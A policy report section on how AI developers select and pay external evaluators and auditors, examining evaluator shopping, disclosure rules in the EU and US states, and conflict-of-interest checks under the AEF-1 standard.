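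Five full evaluations are hard to fit into the 10 to 14 days that outsiders often get before a release. But a company can do a weaker kind of shopping without extra testing, by choosing an evaluator based on what it has learned from past work. If it appoints an evaluator that it knows clears 60% of flawed models instead of 30%, the chance that a cleared model is flawed is about 14%. The company doesn't need to know what the evaluator will conclude about the new model.

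Shopping for evaluators also requires evaluators who disagree, as they did about GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz reports that Sequitur found large improvements in the model's biological abilities where OpenAI's own tests had found little change, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. On cybersecurity, AISI placed the model at the frontier, but Irregular's results showed no improvement over its predecessor. OpenAI published these disagreements, which counts against shopping in this case, because a company that wanted to make the model look less dangerous could have commissioned the same work and reported only the reassuring results.

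### Shopping for ratings and audits

Researchers have studied this behaviour most closely in credit ratings. Before 2008, banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold investors slices of the pools, called tranches. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then typically pay only those whose ratings it used. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) compared tranches rated by one agency with those rated by more than one. Agencies later downgraded the single-rated tranches more often and more severely, as one would expect if some banks had stopped at one rating because a second agency would have been stricter.

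In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) studied collateralised debt obligations, which are securities that repackage other debts. Among tranches with the top rating, AAA, those rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, the opposite of what simple shopping predicts. They also found that an agency adjusted its results upwards, beyond what its own model supported, when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which they call catering. In an earlier study of 916 of these securities, Griffin and Tang found that one leading agency often made such adjustments, and that the securities with the largest adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

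A bank that shops for ratings will have the rejected opinions in its files. There may be no rejected opinion to find if the agency instead catered to the bank by softening its view before the bank had to look elsewhere. A complete selection record could therefore show that an AI developer did not shop for evaluators, even while those evaluators competed to please it because they knew it had alternatives.

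Company audits provide a second test. Chow and Rice (1982) found that American companies were more likely to change auditors after a qualified opinion, in which the auditor expresses reservations about the accounts. But the companies that switched were no more likely than the others to get a clean opinion the next year. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that opinion shopping doesn't work.

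Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, argued that this was the wrong comparison. A company in poor financial health may have an 80% chance of an unfavourable report from its present auditor and a 60% chance from a new one. Switching helps the company, even though it will probably still get an unfavourable report. Lennox used data on British companies to estimate how auditors' opinions depended on a company's circumstances and on whether it had changed auditors. He then predicted the opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice. Companies would have received unfavourable reports more often, which suggests that they were shopping successfully. Some did so by keeping their auditor when a new one would have been stricter.

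The method uses a statistical model to estimate opinions that nobody gave, so the result is less certain than a direct observation. It also needs a lot of data. Lennox could see the opinion on each company in each year, including the year before a switch, because British companies publish their audit reports. Outsiders can't repeat the study for AI developers while so many earlier verdicts stay private.

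### When silence is bad news

One might expect a company with nothing to hide to publish these facts voluntarily. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of this argument in 1981. Suppose each developer's selection process deserves a score from 1 to 5, with 5 the fairest. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it or stay silent, but can't lie. If a developer stays silent, readers assume its score is the average for all silent developers.

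Suppose five companies have scores from 1 to 5, and readers assume that any company that stays silent has the average score of the silent companies. If all five are silent, that average is 3, so the companies with a 4 and a 5 gain by publishing. Once they have published, the average of the remaining scores is 2, so the company with a 3 publishes too. The company with a 2 then publishes to avoid being mistaken for a 1. Only the worst company has no reason to publish, and readers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly, disclosure laws would be unnecessary.

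Disclosure stops early if publishing has drawbacks for the company. Suppose the staff time, legal risk or help to competitors is as bad for a company as losing slightly more than one point of reputation. Companies with a 5 or a 4 still publish, but a company with a 3 would end up with the equivalent of less than 2, so it does better to stay silent and let readers assume 2. Readers then can't tell the mediocre companies from the bad ones, because both stay silent.

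Good reasons for secrecy have a similar effect. A company that has promised confidentiality to rejected candidates cannot publish their names, even if its process was fair, and a company with a worse record can use the same excuse. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous test questions, methods of defeating safeguards and questions that future models might learn from. These are all details of the tests, and withholding them doesn't prevent a company from saying that it approached six organisations and that two declined.

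Unravelling also depends on readers drawing the right conclusion from silence, and many don't. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, published in 2021 as *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or report nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a high one. Players reported high numbers and tended to hide low ones, as the theory predicts. But when nothing was reported, guessers guessed too high on average, so the first player earned more by hiding a low number. Guessers were more sceptical when they learned the true number after each of many rounds. People who read AI evaluations seldom get that kind of feedback.

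The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Film studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, usually because they expect bad reviews. Alexander Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 widely released films and found that those withheld from critics earned 10% to 30% more at the American box office than otherwise similar films. Some filmgoers evidently did not treat the missing reviews as a warning.

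Many people who follow AI safety used to believe that METR had a standing arrangement to test leading models before release. AI Lab Watch found that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. The developers had published little about METR's access, and well-informed readers had assumed the best.

Companies can also mislead readers through what they choose to publish. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that score depended on special software around the model, which scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. Readers could compare the two scores because the benchmark had a standard setup and an outside organisation to run it. The selection of evaluators and review panels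 has neither, so a company can publish only the flattering facts about it and outsiders have nothing to compare them with.

Readers should judge a company's silence by how easily it could answer. A company can say in a sentence, without naming anybody, how many evaluators tested the model, whether any result is missing from the report and whether it could veto publication. If it refuses, readers should think worse of its selection. They can infer much less from its refusal to publish a contract or the names of rejected candidates.

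### Checking records that stay private

A trusted inspector can read files that the public can't. For example, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, inspects an audit firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine, read the working papers and interview the staff. The published report describes the failings they found without naming the audited companies. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

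Inspections can uncover a great deal that published audit reports don't show. In about 46% of the audits reviewed in the PCAOB's 2023 inspections, the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. Inspectors pick many audits because they are riskier, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

An inspector of AI evaluations could read the selection record, the contracts and every earlier result from the evaluators involved, then publish only a short conclusion, for example that the company approached six organisations, three tested the model, and the system card reports all three verdicts. Security concerns need not prevent this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) lists controls that other industries already use, such as on-site reading rooms, escorts, and temporary accounts that open only the files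 an auditor needs.

The inspector can't assume that the selection file is complete. An outside evaluator needs access to the model and usually gets money or free use of it, so the inspector can compare the file with the access logs and with the company's records of what it gave evaluators. If an organisation appears in the access logs but not in the selection file, the company needs to explain the omission. Neither set of records would reveal a candidate who was rejected in an informal conversation, or what a manager privately hoped an evaluator would find.

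Inspectors can also be compromised. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The leaks came from three PCAOB employees, two of whom KPMG hired. People also move between AI companies and their overseers, in a much smaller field.

The evaluator could also mark each redaction in a published report with the reason for it and whether the hidden passage is material, meaning that it would change a reasonable reader's view of the findings. American courts similarly require government agencies in freedom-of-information cases to list, in most cases, what they have withheld and justify each item. METR and Redwood gave a general assurance of this kind about their report on the Hugging Face incident. Marks on individual passages would be better because an inspector could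 later check a few against the full text.

Readers would still depend on the evaluator's judgement of what is material, and the evaluator may want to be invited back. Several cuts that are trivial individually can together remove the main criticism. A mark on the page also cannot show what the evaluator left out of its first draft because it expected the company to object.

A signed statement puts a named person at risk if it is false. Chief executives of American public companies must certify their financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. An AI executive could sign a statement that "no organisation other than those listed gave us a verdict on this model before release". The signature adds little unless some authority can punish a lie, and the signer may not know what a distant team has done.

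The wording of the company's statement matters even more. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one, but didn't mention that he had had one himself. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true. A company could likewise truthfully say it "received no other reports" after hearing worrying findings by phone, so the statement should also cover drafts, oral findings and abandoned tests.

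When an American public company changes auditors, it must disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor, which then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. The company must also disclose if it consulted the new auditor beforehand about the opinion it might give. A similar rule for AI developers would let a dropped evaluator contradict the developer's account. But the two can agree on a bland account because both prefer one, and the rule would not give organisations that the developer never appointed a chance to respond.

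Insiders can reveal what none of these records contains, such as a conversation in which a manager said that an evaluator was too strict. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was fired, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Protection from retaliation therefore needs to cover the evaluator's staff as well as the developer's, and to override confidentiality clauses like those in OpenAI's contracts.

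One person's account can be mistaken, partial or distorted by a grievance, so an investigator should look for a document or a second witness. The absence of a complaint is even weaker evidence. If five people knew that a choice was rigged and each independently had a 10% chance of speaking up, outsiders would hear nothing 59% of the time.

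## What the law lets outsiders demand

Companies seldom have to explain how they chose their evaluators. Laws passed in 2026 have begun to require some disclosure from the largest developers, but they mostly regulate a developer's dealings with its evaluator after the appointment and address much less of how the evaluator is chosen.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. The Act does not require outside evaluators. The requirement to use them comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

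Charnock and colleagues quote the main clause of Appendix 3.5 in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which says signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The developer chooses the evaluators. To qualify, they need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and sound information security, and must agree to protect confidential material. The qualifications don't limit fees or repeat appointments.

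Under the appendix, a signatory need not use outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already been through the process. The second is when the signatory searched early, for example through an open call, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must justify its use of either exception in the model report it sends to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

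The exception for a failed search helps with checking selection, because a developer can hardly show that its search failed without showing where it looked. If the search succeeds, Appendix 3.5 does not require a list of the unsuccessful candidates. The full report also goes to the AI Office, not the public.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can choose who evaluates a model instead of leaving that choice to the developer. It can evaluate the model itself if the developer's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. These experts may come from the scientific panel that advises it on such models. Panel members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, which is much stricter than requiring independence only from the company under review. They must also publish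 declarations of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures for managing conflicts.

Article 92 applies the same independence criterion to experts from outside the panel but doesn't repeat the duty to publish a declaration. It leaves the procedure for selecting experts to implementing rules, so any duty to record who was passed over would have to come from those rules. EU citizens and residents can request documents from the Commission under its general access rules, but the Commission can withhold them to protect privacy or commercial interests.

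Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that breach their duties under the Act or refuse access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaching the Code is not an offence in itself, but a signatory that ignores it will need another way to prove that it complies with the Act.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

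Illinois has gone further by making an outside audit compulsory. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, the published documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditor therefore checks whether the company follows its own procedures, but doesn't have to test a model.

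The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier (most advanced) models. Lawmakers clarified these qualifications in amendments addressing concerns from several groups, including Anthropic, according to Capitol News Illinois.

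SB 315 does not define "financial interest". It also does not limit how many years in a row a firm can audit the same developer, or how much of the firm's income can come from that developer. On a plain reading, the ban applies to the audit firm, not its individual staff, whose conflicts the report must list. The tester in the earlier example who owned $500 of a developer's shares could apparently work on an Illinois audit of that developer if the report disclosed the shares.

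Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The report must name the audit staff and describe the methods the auditor used and the information it reviewed. The developer can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe each cut and give the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy allows.

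No state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out. The developer must keep a copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. If the state obtains the full report or the auditor's working papers, both are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A journalist will usually have to work from the published version.

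Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million.

Two less prominent provisions could help someone check a selection. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the developer can be penalised for failing to follow it. If a developer wrote that it would consider at least three evaluators before each major release, the yearly auditor would have to check whether it had done so, and considering only one could lead to a penalty. The developer can also be penalised for misleading statements about compliance, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. However, a developer can avoid the risk of a penalty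 by writing something vaguer, so customers who care about selection should press for a specific commitment.

Starting in January 2027, the other provision requires large private developers to file a statement naming everyone who owns at least 5% of the company or did so in the previous five years. An investigator could compare those names with an evaluator's funders. SB 315 does not exempt these statements from freedom-of-information requests, though the state's general exemptions might still apply.

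SB 315 is less helpful on the evaluators who test models before release. The developer's transparency report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in its assessments of catastrophic risk. A company could probably meet that requirement without naming the evaluators.

### California and Connecticut

California adopted two related laws on 9 September 2026. One creates a scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary, and no developer has to hire an IVO.

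Under SB 813, a developer that wants an independent verification organization (IVO) chooses its own and can pay it market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest, operates and is managed independently of the company it assesses, and reaches its conclusions free of that company's control. The bill does not ban ties of any particular size or duration, so much depends on the rules the agency writes. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

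Under SB 813, each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on changes in its funding or governance that bear on its independence. The agency can suspend or end a designation over conflicts that impair independence or over material misrepresentations. The bill imposes no fines, and developers can still use an organisation that has lost its designation.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates anyone who carries out a "covered" AI audit. SB 813 defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, which would leave out most voluntary testing of models before release. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must join a public registry from January 2029, and the public can report misconduct by registered auditors. An auditor can't take on a client if a financial, business, employment or other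 relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Auditors who break the rules can be removed from the registry and referred to the attorney general.

An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The summary of the enacted version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the client while taking part in the audit. An auditor could apparently start job talks with a client as soon as a favourable audit ended, unless the state decided that the prospect had already impaired the auditor's objectivity. The law does protect whistleblowers on the auditor's staff from retaliation by their employer.

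HB 5222 (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) allows Connecticut's consumer protection department to approve up to five IVOs for a pilot licensing programme, and requires a university policy institute to evaluate the programme. Kalkar and colleagues report that participation is voluntary and that certification can help a company defend itself in a civil case. Outsiders could easily survey a pool of at most five IVOs.

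### The bills in Congress

Federal law does not yet require independent audits of frontier developers. In June 2026 two members of Congress from different parties released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which proposed audits twice a year by independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft would override some state laws on AI governance and protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection might encourage more organisations to apply for licences, but it would also remove one of the few deterrents to lenient audits.

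The draft's successor, the FRONTIER AI Act, was introduced in the House in July with bipartisan support. It would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the developer would hire the IVO, which would report to federal overseers. The bill had not become law by October 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

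A federal law could also change what Illinois enforces. Under SB 315, the state can recognise federal rules that are at least as strict as its own, including on third-party audits, and developers can then follow those instead. If the federal rules did not cover how auditors are selected, stronger state rules on selection might have little effect.

### The missing selection record

The table compares the rules in force or already enacted in the EU, Illinois and California.

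| Rules | Who chooses the evaluator | Main test of independence | What outsiders can see | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | External, independent and adequately qualified | Little, since the full report goes to the AI Office | Fines only for breaching the AI Act itself |
| EU Commission evaluations | Commission | Independent of every AI provider | Panel members' declarations of interests | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million if the developer refuses access |
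| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | No financial interest either way, and no fee tied to the result | Summary and redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an IVO | Free of the client's control, and no fee tied to the result | The state's criteria for designation | IVO loses its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Company under audit | No relationship reasonably expected to impair independence | Registry of auditors | Removal and referral to the attorney general |

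Neither SB 315 nor SB 813 requires a developer to reveal whom it considered and rejected, and the summary of AB 1405 lists no such duty. The EU's exception for a failed search comes closest to such a duty, but it applies only when the developer has appointed nobody.

The omission allows opinion shopping even where the law requires audits. Suppose a developer in Illinois hires an audit firm in January, learns in May that the firm has found serious breaches, and ends the contract before the firm delivers its report. The developer then hires a second firm, which clears it in November. The developer must publish a report within 30 days of receiving it, but it never received the first one. On a plain reading, it has met its duty to have a yearly audit and need not mention the first firm. American public companies must disclose a change of auditor, but SB 315 has no equivalent rule.

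Outsiders will still be able to see from the published reports when a developer changes auditors from one year to the next, and whether the change followed a critical report. A developer should have to explain itself once outsiders present modest initial evidence, and the reports could be enough for that. They won't soon support a statistical study like Lennox's of British companies, because even ten developers would produce only 50 reports in five years.

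A lawsuit might force a developer to disclose more. Under SB 813, an audit that follows one of the state's standards is relevant evidence when someone claims that an AI system harmed them, but it does not settle the case. If a developer relied on such an audit in court, the claimant would have a good argument for demanding records of how the developer chose the auditor. But this could happen only after someone has been harmed, and a settlement could keep the records private.

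Legislators could close most of the gap by requiring the audit report to state how many firms the developer approached, how many declined and whether any other firm had begun the work. Illinois's emergency management agency must publish a report by January 2029 and every year after that. The agency's report can recommend changes to the law, so it would be a natural place to propose this requirement.

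California may be able to require IVOs to ask each client about other candidates, and to report the answer or the client's refusal to give one, without a new law. SB 813 sets only the minimum that the agency must consider, so the agency could add this requirement itself. American auditing standards already require a new financial auditor to ask its predecessor why the client changed auditors. An IVO would have to rely on its client's word, but there would at least be a record of any false answer.

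### How strict the rules should be

Supporters of licensed private evaluators argue that legislators and government agencies understand AI less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules can't keep up with it. They say governments should set safety outcomes and let private verifiers compete to find the best ways of checking them. AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers, who would have a financial reason to be lenient. It prefers compulsory liability insurance, because insurers would lose their own money if they judged a risk badly.

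Both sides rely on competition, but its effect depends on what the buyer wants. A developer that needs to convince sceptical customers may pay more for a demanding evaluator, while one that only needs a certificate will prefer a lenient one. A legal requirement creates many buyers who only need the certificate, so a compulsory scheme needs stricter rules on independence than a voluntary one.

But strict rules can exclude much of an already small field. Suppose there are five developers and 40 organisations that could do the work, and each organisation has a 30% chance of a disqualifying tie to any given developer. A rule against ties to the developer under review, which is roughly the approach in Illinois and California, would leave 28 organisations on average. A rule like the EU's, against ties to any of the five, would leave about seven if the ties were independent of one another. In practice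 more would remain, because an organisation that works with one developer often works with others, but those left might include few with recent experience of the most advanced models.

The EU's rule covers conflicts of interest that the American laws miss. An evaluator with no ties to the company it is assessing may still be lenient because it hopes for work from the rest of the industry and doesn't want a reputation for being difficult. It could also have a stake in a competitor and be too harsh. The rule is easier to apply to experts whom the Commission appoints for occasional investigations than to a market of yearly audits. A bill introduced in Ohio would nevertheless apply a similar rule to that kind of market, by requiring licensed IVOs to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry.

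Under loose rules, a dependent evaluator can truthfully call itself legally independent. A firm that earned 90% of its income from one developer could arguably audit that developer under SB 315, since the fees are lawful and the Act doesn't limit them. Anthropic has also partnered with the consultancy Accenture to create an evaluation practice. Whether Accenture could audit Anthropic in Illinois would depend on whether a court thought the partnership gave either company a financial interest in the other.

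Security rules can also limit who is able to serve as an auditor. Illinois's SB 315 lets the developer restrict note-taking, require auditors to work on its premises and impose confidentiality terms. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body that designates independent verification organizations (IVOs), or a contractor it trusts, carry out the security checks. That body would also receive the full findings, including confidential material. Illinois does not guarantee any regulator that access.

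They also propose enlarging the pool of evaluators through training, certification and proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories use. This would make strict rules less likely to cause a shortage of evaluators, but it will take years, and the first Illinois audits are due in 2028. In the meantime, the best approach is probably to ban the few ties that are both serious and easy to define, such as result-based fees, job talks during an audit and shares held by the lead auditor, and to require disclosure of the rest. Legislators could tighten the bans as more evaluators qualify.

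A duty to disclose how the developer made its choice has much smaller drawbacks, because it disqualifies nobody and the developer could give the names of rejected candidates to a regulator in confidence.

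## Checking declarations of interest

Laws and contracts ban only a few of the ties that could sway an evaluator and leave the rest to disclosure. Evaluators write those disclosures themselves, so anyone who plans to rely on one should check it. An outsider can do much of this without the developer's help, because jobs, grants and investments often leave public traces.

### What AEF-1 requires

In September 2026, executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. No common rule defines "independent" for such voluntary work. The closest is AEF-1, published on 4 December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations.

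The forum's members largely wrote the standard for themselves. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. SecureBio helped develop AEF-1, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that its staff contributed to the standard. Few other people had the experience to write such a standard, but its authors also had a reason to avoid rules that would disqualify their own colleagues.

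AEF-1's main rules on independence are in sections 2.2 and 2.4, and evaluators also fill in a checklist. The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman quotes and criticises both sections in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). Under section 2.2, the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. This test is lenient, because a developer that provides half of an evaluator's income arguably doesn't control the evaluator, even though the evaluator depends on it heavily.

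Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. These include equity ties, such as any stake a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and simultaneous employment, where someone on the evaluation team also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

To meet AEF-1's standard on payment, SecureBio says it states in every public report whether it received funding and refuses any funding that depends on the results. AEF-1 is weaker on recusal. Section 2.4 only requires testers to disclose ties, so a tester who has declared one can apparently carry on testing.

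The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts covers almost anything but is hard to enforce. An evaluator that writes "no relevant conflicts" is making a judgement about relevance that nobody can prove wrong. If it falsely answers "no" to a question about current jobs, an outsider can use a staff page to disprove the answer. Outsiders therefore get most of AEF-1's value from its specific questions, and gaps in those questions do the most harm.

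### How evaluators' own policies differ

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR accepts donations, but not from employees of frontier AI companies. It says it has never taken funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that the organisation generally asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to develop into an industry like other well-established ones.

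A paid evaluator depends on clients, while METR depends on donors, and on the companies for access and tokens. METR is in a stronger position than most because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Losing one company's goodwill would hurt its research but probably wouldn't force METR to close.

Apollo also refuses grants and investments from any organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation, which is stricter than AEF-1's duty to disclose. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information in a draft but does not let them remove unfavourable findings, and it states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

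To decide which ties matter, METR staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Unlike a checklist, this test covers ties that nobody thought to list and takes account of what each person did, so a friendship matters more if the friend wrote the conclusions than if she fixed a server.

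Its weakness is that METR's staff have to guess how an outsider would react. People who work in a field where everyone knows everyone may see nothing unusual in a tie that would startle a pension-fund manager. METR could easily fix this by showing the notes in confidence to a few people with no connection to AI and asking whether any of the ties surprise them.

### Tracing the ties

A check starts with a list of the organisation's funders and investors and a list of everyone who designed, ran, wrote up or supervised the evaluation, including any directors who could have overruled the staff.

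The next step is to search for ties between those people and the developer or its competitors. American nonprofits file yearly tax returns that name their directors and best-paid staff, and private foundations must also list their grants and investments. In Britain, Companies House publishes the directors and shareholders of private companies. American start-ups can keep their shareholders secret, but they usually advertise well-known investors when they raise money. Staff pages, CVs and archived websites give career histories. The credits in system cards are easy to overlook. Bak-Coleman found that a co-author of a Transluce report evaluating OpenAI's GPT-4o had consulted for OpenAI and was listed as a contributor to that model's system card.

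An investigator should record a start date, an end date and a source for every tie, then compare the dates with those of the evaluation, because a job that ended ten years ago is a very different tie from one that ended last month. Published maps of the field are useful for finding leads. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps links between AI companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman made the map with extensive help from AI and invited readers to report errors, so investigators should confirm each link at its source.

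The investigator then compares each tie with the exact question on the evaluator's form. Someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer "no" to a question about whether they work there. The tie may still matter, but the fault is in the question, so it would be wrong to accuse that person of lying.

If each member of a six-person team has an independent 30% chance of a past tie to the developer, there is an 88% chance that at least one member has a tie. Finding one is therefore unremarkable, and the important question is whether the team declared it. A search that finds no undeclared ties is only mildly reassuring. If it has an independent 60% chance of finding each one, it will miss a single tie 40% of the time, but it will miss all of three ties only about 6% of the time.

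Finally, before publishing anything, the investigator should ask the evaluator who knew about each undeclared tie, who decided that it did not need declaring, and what the person with the tie did on the project. An evaluator that follows METR's test should already have notes that answer these questions.

Asking also matters because some ties leave no public trace. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support only then. OpenAI had also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about OpenAI's role.

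Epoch said that its contract had stopped it from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder to be open with the contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that it was withholding a separate set from OpenAI to check the results. The score may well have been sound, but readers couldn't take the partnership into account when they first read about the test. No search of public records would have revealed the contract. An investigator should therefore ask every evaluator whether any agreement prevents it from naming a funder or client. An evaluator bound to secrecy can't honestly say no, and a refusal to answer suggests that such an agreement may exist.

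### Jobs before and after an evaluation

Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and then tests its models. Their father has invested in the company and funds the evaluator's organisation through a charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this. An honest evaluator would have to declare all of it under the general duty, but the specific questions exist partly for evaluators who are reluctant to disclose their interests.

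The question about employment covers only people who work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. Scientific journals also cover past ties. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The standard disclosure form for medical journals covers the previous 36 months for most ties.

Either period would cover the Transluce co-author, because OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, less than two and a half years before Bak-Coleman wrote. Both would also cover a METR employee who had recently left OpenAI and was credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI among others. Bak-Coleman found no mention of that earlier job in the report's AEF-1 checklist. Readers need to know about former jobs to take them into account, though neither case shows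 that anyone's judgement suffered. People who have worked at a company often know best where to look for its mistakes, and some leave because they disagree with it.

A prospective job can be a bigger conflict of interest than a past one, because the company can still withhold it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bak-Coleman reports that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

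That answer was correct, since the evaluator did not yet work for Anthropic. AEF-1's question has a gap, because it does not require evaluators to disclose such talks. METR disclosed them anyway in its own report, and that disclosure is Bak-Coleman's source, so the case does not show METR hiding a conflict.

Disclosure may still not have been enough. California's AB 1405 will bar auditors from seeking a job with a client while they take part in its audit. Under a similar rule, the evaluator would have had to end the talks or leave the project. Anthropic was preparing a public share offering that could be the largest ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A job offer then might well have included valuable shares.

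Readers also had to take more of this assessment on trust than usual. METR stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so that other developers would not see confidential information. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but outsiders still could not redo the analysis. The evaluators' ties matter more in such cases because readers have to rely on the people who saw the evidence.

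It is harder to say which way the job talks could have biased the result. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A faster pace might alarm regulators but impress investors, so an evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic would have had no obvious answer to aim for. The assessment also took about 11 weeks, and METR reported disagreements within its team, which suggests that no single person dictated the conclusion. A sensible follow-up is to ask METR what the evaluator worked on, when the talks began and whether colleagues without such a tie reviewed that part of the work.

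### Competitors' stakes

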